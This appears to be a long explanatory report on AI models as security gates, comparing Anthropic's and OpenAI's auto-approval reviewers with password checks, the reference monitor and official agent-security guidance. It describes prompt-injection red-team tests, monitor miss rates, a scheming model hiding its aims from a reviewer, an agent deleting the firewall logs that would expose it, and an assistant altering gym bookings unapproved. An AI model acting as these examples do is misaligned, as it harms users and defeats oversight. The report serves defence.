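Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen auto mode, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Across both sets, the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Auto mode also improved on the unseen attacks, catching about half of those it had previously missed, though it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

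Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding tools with 72 indirect injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the company's reviewing feature turned on.

This result is much weaker evidence about auto mode than it seems, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. Their average failure rate with no permission checks was 0.09%, so the reviewing model had almost nothing to stop. With 72 scenarios and no successful attacks, the 95% upper limit on the share of such scenarios that would succeed is also about 4% (3 ÷ 72). Repeating each scenario ten times adds less information than using 720 different ones would.

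The attackers developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the test. The attacks were therefore equally unfamiliar to all the models, which made the comparison fair, but the results provide little evidence of how the models would perform against attackers who adapt.

The review made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without it, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded, so the review prevented roughly two thirds of those successes. OpenAI had meanwhile released a new version of its feature, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the results.

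### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's feature is called Auto-review. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where ordinary software limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Auto-review applies only when Codex asks to do something outside these limits. A second agent then decides whether to allow it, in place of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. A person would otherwise have had to decide on the remaining 720, but the reviewing agent approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

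In a sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. The other 0.9% is at most a rough false reject rate, because people approve too much, as in the phone permission study, so some of the denials may have been right. In synthetic tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of actions caused by three serious kinds of prompt injection. Including less serious kinds, such as tampering with data, lowered the second figure to 90.2%. OpenAI's researchers often judged that the actions Auto-review had allowed in these extra cases were not serious enough to block.

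OpenAI's 99.3% and the successful attacks in Trajectory Labs' test can both be accurate, because the two tests measured different things. OpenAI gave its reviewer actions to judge, whereas Trajectory Labs tested the whole product, including any harmful step that never reached the reviewer. The tests also used different models and attacks. The rate for the whole product matters more to users.

Both companies' features have safeguards that limit the damage from a wrong decision, which the Instagram tool seems to have lacked. In Codex, the sandbox applies regardless of what the agent writes, except when a request is approved. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, explains that turning the feature on doesn't widen the sandbox. Codex also interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, so it can't keep trying variations indefinitely.

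### What the makers do not guarantee

Neither company presents its feature as a guarantee of security. Anthropic states that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. When it introduced the feature, Anthropic described it as a substantial improvement for users who had turned all checks off, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action.

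The August study doesn't contradict that earlier statement, because its testers were not careful, but it suggests that the second group is smaller than its members may believe. Before replacing auto mode with manual approval, a company should check whether its developers actually consider the requests, for instance by inserting harmless test requests that they ought to refuse.

Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Attack tests by people and automated systems had found cases where it approved commands it should have denied. OpenAI was fixing these, but does not expect such systems ever to provide deterministic guarantees. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on the feature to stop a model deliberately hiding its aims, since that model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. According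 to OpenAI's documentation, the feature should complement good sandbox design, not replace it.

An 11% false accept rate would be unacceptable in a password check, and in a coding tool it is acceptable only as an improvement on what users do now. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's article of the same name, Willison (2026) accepts that the feature is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that one dangerous command in nine still got through, and he wants more independent evidence on prompt injection. He looks for ways to run agents without access to the data and tools that could do harm, so that a wrong approval does less damage.

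## Conventional authentication and ways to combine it with a model

Most applications with a model gate also have a conventional login system, so their owners can often choose which one makes a decision. The conventional system also has weaknesses, mostly in the people and recovery procedures around it.

### How an ordinary password check works

A login server doesn't need a copy of the password. When a user chooses one, the server generates a random value called a *salt* and runs the password and the salt through a hash function. The result, the hash, is a string of fixed length that is impractical to turn back into the password. The server stores the salt and the hash and discards the password. At each login, it repeats the calculation with whatever the user types:

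grant access only if hash(typed password, salt) = stored hash

Changing one character of the entered password changes the whole hash, so an almost correct password is rejected just like a random one. The salt gives two people with the same password different hashes, so anyone who steals the file has to attack each account separately.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current rules for US government agencies. Its technical chapter, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, calls for a salt of at least 32 bits and a hash function that takes a lot of work to compute. This work hardly matters for one login, but a thief testing billions of guesses against a stolen password file has to repeat it for each guess. NIST also recommends a further round of hashing with a secret key that the server stores separately, for example in a hardware security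 module. Without that key, testing guesses against the stolen file is impractical.

Some of the rules contradict advice that many people still follow. A password needs at least 15 characters if it is the only proof of identity, and eight if the user also has a second factor. The server must not require a mixture of symbols or a new password every few months, though it must force a change when there is evidence of a compromise. It must reject new passwords that appear on a list of common or stolen ones, and check the whole entry, not just the first few characters. It may accept a few specified mistakes, such as a stray space at the end or the wrong case in the first letter. A model gate may also accept entries with mistakes, but its owner can't list in advance which mistakes it will accept.

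The server also counts consecutive failed logins on each account. After at most 100, it must disable the password, and the user has to set up a new one. NIST chose 100 as a compromise between the chance of a lucky guess at a six-digit code and the number of people who would need to recover their accounts.

A conventional login can count every wrong password as a failure. Deciding what to count is harder when a model is the gate, because a request to translate something may be an attack or an innocent question.

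### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1%, an attacker has an even chance of getting in after 693 tries.

A random 16-character code is far harder to guess. If each character can be any of 62 letters and digits, there are 62^16, or about 4.8 × 10^28, possible codes. Someone who never repeats a guess has an n ÷ 62^16 chance of finding the code within n guesses.

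| What the attacker faces | Chance per try | Chance within 100 tries | Chance within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gate that wrongly grants one attempt in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Model gate that wrongly grants one attempt in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Random six-digit code | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Random 16-character code | 2 × 10^−29 | 2 × 10^−27 | 2 × 10^−26 |

The second row uses the failure rate that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra against direct attacks. Even with NIST's limit of 100 failures, that rate would give an attacker about 100 times their chance against a six-digit code. The limit applies to each account separately, so an attacker who makes 100 tries on each of 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting into at least one. If the model guards one secret for all users, the attacker needs only one success and may be able to open as many accounts as they like.

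Real attempts on a model gate are not independent. Suppose one message in a thousand always gets past a model and the others never do. An attacker who picks one message at random and sends it 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of success, while one who picks a message at random each time has a 63% chance. Once an attacker finds a message that works, it will keep working for them and for anyone they share it with.

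Differences between gates can make the formula overestimate an attacker's chance of getting in. If half of all gates wrongly grant 0.2% of attempts and the other half grant none, the average is still 0.1%, but 1,000 tries would get an attacker through only 43% of the gates.

A wrong guess at a random code rules out one candidate and reveals nothing else, but the wording of a model's refusal can help an attacker decide what to change in the next attempt. Passwords that people choose fall somewhere in between because attackers try the popular ones first, which is why NIST requires a list of forbidden passwords. David C points out that the attacker's need to experiment can also help defenders, who may detect an attack early from a log of failed tool calls.

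*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) discusses the cost of defeating a security mechanism, or its *work factor*. A four-letter password has 26^4, or 456,976, possibilities. That might be enough against someone typing at a terminal, but a computer that tests a million passwords per second would try them all in under half a second. The paper adds that for many mechanisms nobody can calculate the work factor, because the attacker has to find a mistake in the implementation, and it is hard to estimate how long that will take.

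Login software has bugs too, like any other program, but engineers can look for them and fix them, and the effort needed to guess a random code is known. With a model gate, the attacker's most obvious route is to keep rewording the request, and nobody can calculate how much effort that will take.

### The three demands on a reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported an expert panel's plan for protecting such systems from malicious users who already had legitimate access. The panel recommended building them around a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three demands:

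1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always invokes it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The third demand follows from the mechanism's importance. Unless someone can show that the mechanism works correctly in every case, there is no basis for certifying the system as secure.

A model gate in effect fails the first demand. A user normally can't change the model's weights or delete its instructions, but can use prompt injection to change which rule the model applies, with the same result as editing the rule.

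Whether a model gate meets the second demand depends on the software around it. Payment software that cannot run without an approval always invokes the gate, but an agent that controls when the gate is called may skip it. Anderson adds that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the first and third demands itself. The fixed rules that let some actions past the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode are therefore part of the gate.

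The third demand is the hardest for a model to meet. Anderson judged that Honeywell's GCOS III operating system failed it because the system and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, and people can't inspect them to determine which requests the model will grant.

Testing can't make up for this. The Air Force had used "tiger teams", groups of experts who tried to break into computer systems, and at the time no known team had failed. Anderson still doubted their value because the results depended so much on who was on the team. If a team did fail to break in, one could conclude only that the system's security was unknown.

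A password comparison can meet the third demand because it takes only a few lines of code, which is little enough to check completely, though someone still has to check it. But those lines usually run inside a large application on a much larger operating system, and a mistake in either can let an attacker bypass the comparison.

### Design principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder also listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. They intended these as warnings, so a design that violates one needs careful review but isn't necessarily insecure. Seven of them bear directly on model gates:

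| Principle | What it requires | How a model gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | The design is small and simple | Badly, for the same reason that it fails Anderson's third demand |
| Fail-safe defaults | The gate refuses unless it has a reason to permit | Well, if software treats every reply except an exact approval as a refusal, although the model can still approve wrongly |
| Complete mediation | The gate checks every access | Well, if ordinary code sends every request through it |
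| Open design | Security depends on a key, not on attackers' ignorance of the design | Badly, if publishing the system prompt would help attackers |
| Separation of privilege | Access requires two independent keys | Badly alone, but a model and a separate check in code can satisfy it |
| Least privilege | Each program has only the access it needs | As well as the owner's choice of permissions allows |
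| Psychological acceptability | People find it easy to use the protection correctly | Well for users who ask in ordinary language, less well for an owner who has to predict what an instruction will do |

The argument for fail-safe defaults is that people notice the mistakes they cause. When a gate admits only people on a list, anyone left off by mistake is likely to complain. When it admits everyone except people on a list, anyone left off by mistake gets in, and normal use may never reveal the error. An input filter that looks for known attacks has the same weakness, and David C warns against relying on one.

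Reusing old decisions can also violate complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder advise being suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the user's rights may have changed since. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes the same problem in a hypothetical AI customer service agent that checks permissions only when it starts up. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can then use the agent's old approvals to reach account functions that should require a new check each time.

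### Stolen passwords and deceived staff

Even a perfect password check can let in a thief who has the password, because the code verifies only that the entry matches. NIST states that passwords do not resist phishing, in which an attacker uses a fake website to trick someone into entering their login details.

Cryptographic keys solve much of this problem. The user's device holds a private key, and the server holds the matching public key. At login, the server sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the server checks the signature. In one version that NIST accepts, the signed reply is also tied to the website's name, so a reply that a fake site obtains is useless on the real one, even if the user doesn't notice the fake. An attacker who steals the server's records can't use them to log in, because they contain only public keys.

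People who lose their login details often have to ask a help desk for new ones, and an impostor can do the same. In July 2025, Clorox, which makes cleaning products, sued its IT contractor Cognizant over a 2023 cyberattack. According to *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (Today's General Counsel), the contract required help desk staff to verify callers with a Clorox system called MyID and to notify certain people after any reset. Clorox alleges that in August 2023 a criminal phoned the desk, posed as an employee and got past the identity checks twice in one day. It says that staff handed over passwords and reset the second authentication factor.

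Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes partial call transcripts included in the lawsuit. In one, the caller allegedly says he can't connect because he has no password, and the help desk agent offers to give him one. The transcripts allegedly show staff resetting passwords without asking for even an employee number or a manager's name.

Cognizant denies responsibility. Its spokesman says in CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication* that Clorox hired the company only for narrow help desk services, that it performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. He also blames Clorox's own defences for the damage. Clorox sued for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation, according to TechRadar's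 *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a California judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim in March 2026 but let most of the $380 million case continue. The ruling doesn't establish whether the allegations are true.

If these claims are true, the help desk had a rule that no software enforced. A reset tool that stayed locked until MyID confirmed the caller's identity would have stopped the criminal however helpful the staff were, and it would work equally well if a model answered the calls. Asking for an employee number or a manager's name would have been a weaker safeguard, since an impostor can often find both. NIST forbids agencies to set up similar security questions, such as "What was the name of your first pet?", when users choose a password.

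The alternative to a model gate is often a fallible person, as in this case. A single incident gives no error rate, so it doesn't show whether people or models make fewer mistakes. But people are probably harder to fool repeatedly, because a caller has to persuade one member of staff at a time and the next may react differently, while a message that works on a model is likely to work in every other chat with the same model and instructions.

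### Letting code decide and the model interpret

The safest way to use a model in these systems is to give it a job in which its mistakes can't open the gate. Suppose a bank's customer asks an assistant to send £200 to her sister:

1. The ordinary login system has already established who the customer is.
2. The model turns her message into a structured request, with an action, an amount and the number of a saved payee.
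3. Code checks that the payee is on her list, that she has the money and that the payment is within her limit. It takes her identity from the login session, never from anything the model writes.
4. Code makes the payment or refuses it.

An attacker who takes control of the model in step 2 can request only payments that the customer could have made herself. That is a large improvement, but the model could still pick the wrong saved payee, and the code couldn't detect that she meant someone else.

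Secrets should stay out of the model's input for the same reason. A model can't translate, paraphrase or hint at a key it has never received, and the statistical attacks on protected numbers don't work either. An agent can still use a key through a *proxy*, a separate program that adds the key to the agent's requests after they leave the agent. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests this arrangement. The proxy also has to limit which requests it accepts, because otherwise an attacker who controls the agent could use the key for any purpose without knowing it.

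A fact that the system's behaviour depends on is harder to hide. A company could keep its top price out of a negotiating model's input and have code reject any offer above it. But if the price is a whole number of pounds from 1 to 1,024, a seller who can find out whether the code would accept a given offer needs only ten answers to identify it, because each answer can halve the remaining range (2^10 = 1,024). The company would have to restrict the number of offers, as a login server restricts password guesses.

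### When both must accept, and when either may

A model can also serve as an extra check after the code, with both required to approve a request. Adding the model can't raise the false accept rate, because a wrongful request must still get past the code. It can raise the false reject rate, because the model may refuse people the code would have admitted.

The reverse holds if approval from either the code or the model is enough. An honest user then has two chances to get in, so false rejects can't exceed the code's own rate, but an attacker also has two chances.

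The table shows the results for invented error rates. Each range covers every possible overlap between the code's mistakes and the model's.

| Who must accept | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 1% | 2% |
| Model alone | 10% | 5% |
| Both | 0% to 1% | 5% to 7% |
| Either | 10% to 11% | 0% to 2% |

The difference matters most when an attacker finds a message that always persuades the model, which raises the model's false accept rate to 100%. If the model and the conventional check must both accept, the combined rate is still no more than 1%, but if acceptance by either is enough, it is 100%.

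The guarantee holds only if the code's decision doesn't depend on the model. If the code relies on the model to identify the user, an attacker who deceives the model gets past both. The guarantee also fails if the owner loosens the code's rules because they expect the model to catch the rest. The extra refusals can be a serious drawback, as Jing and colleagues found when they added a second model.

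Account recovery is a second way into an account, so passing either the login check or the recovery check is enough, even if nobody designed the system that way. Suppose a login check wrongly admits one impostor in a million, but the help desk believes one in 100. An impostor will go to the help desk, so the login check will make no difference. Instagram's recovery tool had this kind of weakness when, as Meta admits, the system failed to check email addresses properly. A second factor protects an account only if the recovery process also requires it or something equally strong.

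Coding tools can create the same arrangement when they let a user override the reviewing model's refusal. The refusal is then only a warning, which is weaker than a block because the user can dismiss it. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 dangerous commands, the model allowed 116, and the paid testers had approved 800 of the 937 that it blocked. If those testers had reviewed every blocked command and made the same decisions, 916 of the 1,053, or 87%, would have run. Real users would probably do better, because they would see few requests and would know that the model had objected to each one.

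### Official advice

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) put prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models and gave system prompt leakage its own entry. In that entry, quoted by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, OWASP says that developers should not consider the system prompt a secret, "nor should it be used as a security control". By this standard, none of the four jobs of a model gate should depend on the system prompt alone. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues add that a model should not be the only judge of any decision with serious consequences.

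The NCSC's advice has become more detailed over the past year. In December 2025, David C proposed that developers treat a language model as a *confused deputy*, a program with more privileges than the person who tricks it into using them. Developers can normally fix such a program, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant handling a stranger's email would therefore lose access to any tool the stranger may not use.

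In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance written jointly by the NCSC and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US. It says organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and should never give them broad access. It also suggests considering whether simpler automation, or dropping the task, would carry less risk.

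In one of its invented examples, an organisation gives a purchasing agent wide access to finances, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

The newest advice is a blog post from 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that it is interim and that formal guidance will eventually replace it. As Turner describes it, organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, then write down what it must never do. They should tell the agent when to stop and ask, but should not rely on instructions alone. Other recommendations include:

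- running every agent in a sandbox, with network access denied by default where possible
- giving each agent its own identity, the fewest permissions it needs and credentials that expire quickly
- keeping logs that nobody can alter
- making it possible to halt the agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network connection
- trying out autonomous work during office hours before letting it run at night or at weekends

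The May guidance would rule out most uses of a model as the only gate to anything valuable. The August advice is more permissive, since it describes how to supervise agents in higher-risk work, with human oversight and controls that software enforces. This may be because it is written for organisations that have already decided to build autonomous systems. Both documents give expert judgement and report no error rates, so an owner can't learn from them how much safer each measure makes a system. But both treat instructions to the model as weak protection, which is consistent with the experiments.

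### When nobody can write the rule

Some decisions don't fit any rule. A shop may want to refund a customer whose suit arrived the day after a funeral, a case nobody will have listed in advance. A person or a model has to use judgement, so there is no correct check in code to combine with the model's decision, though code can still limit the damage from a bad one.

Spending limits do this most directly. Suppose a refund assistant receives 200 wrongful claims of £40 each day and grants 5% of them:

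expected daily loss = 200 × 5% × £40 = £400

If the claimants share a message that always works, the loss rises to £8,000 a day. A limit on each refund wouldn't prevent this, because every claim is small. A limit of £1,000 a day on all refunds together would cap the loss at that amount even if the assistant judged claims badly, provided that code keeps the tally and the model can't change it.

Once the day's refund limit is reached, honest customers can't get refunds, and someone could use up the limit on purpose. Login systems have a similar problem, since anyone can lock an account by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. NIST lets agencies use additional measures to make such lockouts less likely. The shop could pass claims above the limit to its staff instead of refusing them.

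Making actions reversible helps when a mistake causes harm other than financial loss. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) publicised a case that ABC News had reported. An AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. If the booking system had kept the old list for a day, the removal would have been easy to correct. A bank can hold a payment overnight, and a file system can move files to a recycle bin instead of erasing them.

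A reversible action is safer only if someone notices the mistake in time. Saltzer and Schroeder compare recording a breach, instead of preventing it, to putting a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in easily but can't avoid damaging the cabinet, so the owner will know. They warn that computers rarely work this way, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the records. In another example from the May guidance, an employee asks an agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. An agent should therefore have no access to the records that would reveal its mistakes.

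Disclosure is especially hard to reverse. An owner can replace a leaked password, but a patient can't replace a leaked diagnosis.

Asking the user to confirm an action brings in the one person who knows what they wanted. But people approve requests too readily, and NIST has changed its rules to account for this. Some login systems used to show a code on two devices and ask the user to confirm that the codes matched. Attackers found that they could send repeated requests until the user approved one to make the requests stop. NIST no longer accepts this method and requires the user to transfer the code from one device to the other, which is hard to do without paying attention.

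Approvals of an agent's actions could work similarly. Before an agent deletes a database, for example, the user might have to type the database's name. Ordinary code should display the exact action, because a model under an attacker's control could describe it misleadingly. The evidence for this method comes from logins, so a developer would need to test whether it also makes people more careful with agents. Typing a confirmation for every step would be far too slow, but a system could require it only for the few actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

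The NCSC distinguishes between people who approve actions in advance and people who watch an agent and can intervene. Watching interrupts the work less, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* notes that agents can act faster than people can review what they do. By the time a supervisor sees a mistake, the agent may have repeated it many times. Supervision therefore works best with a spending limit and a delay, which give the supervisor time to react.

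For some jobs, none of these measures would work. If a model had to decide thousands of times a day who may see a medical record, a spending limit would not apply, nobody could undo a disclosure, and people could not review every request with care. For such cases, David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.
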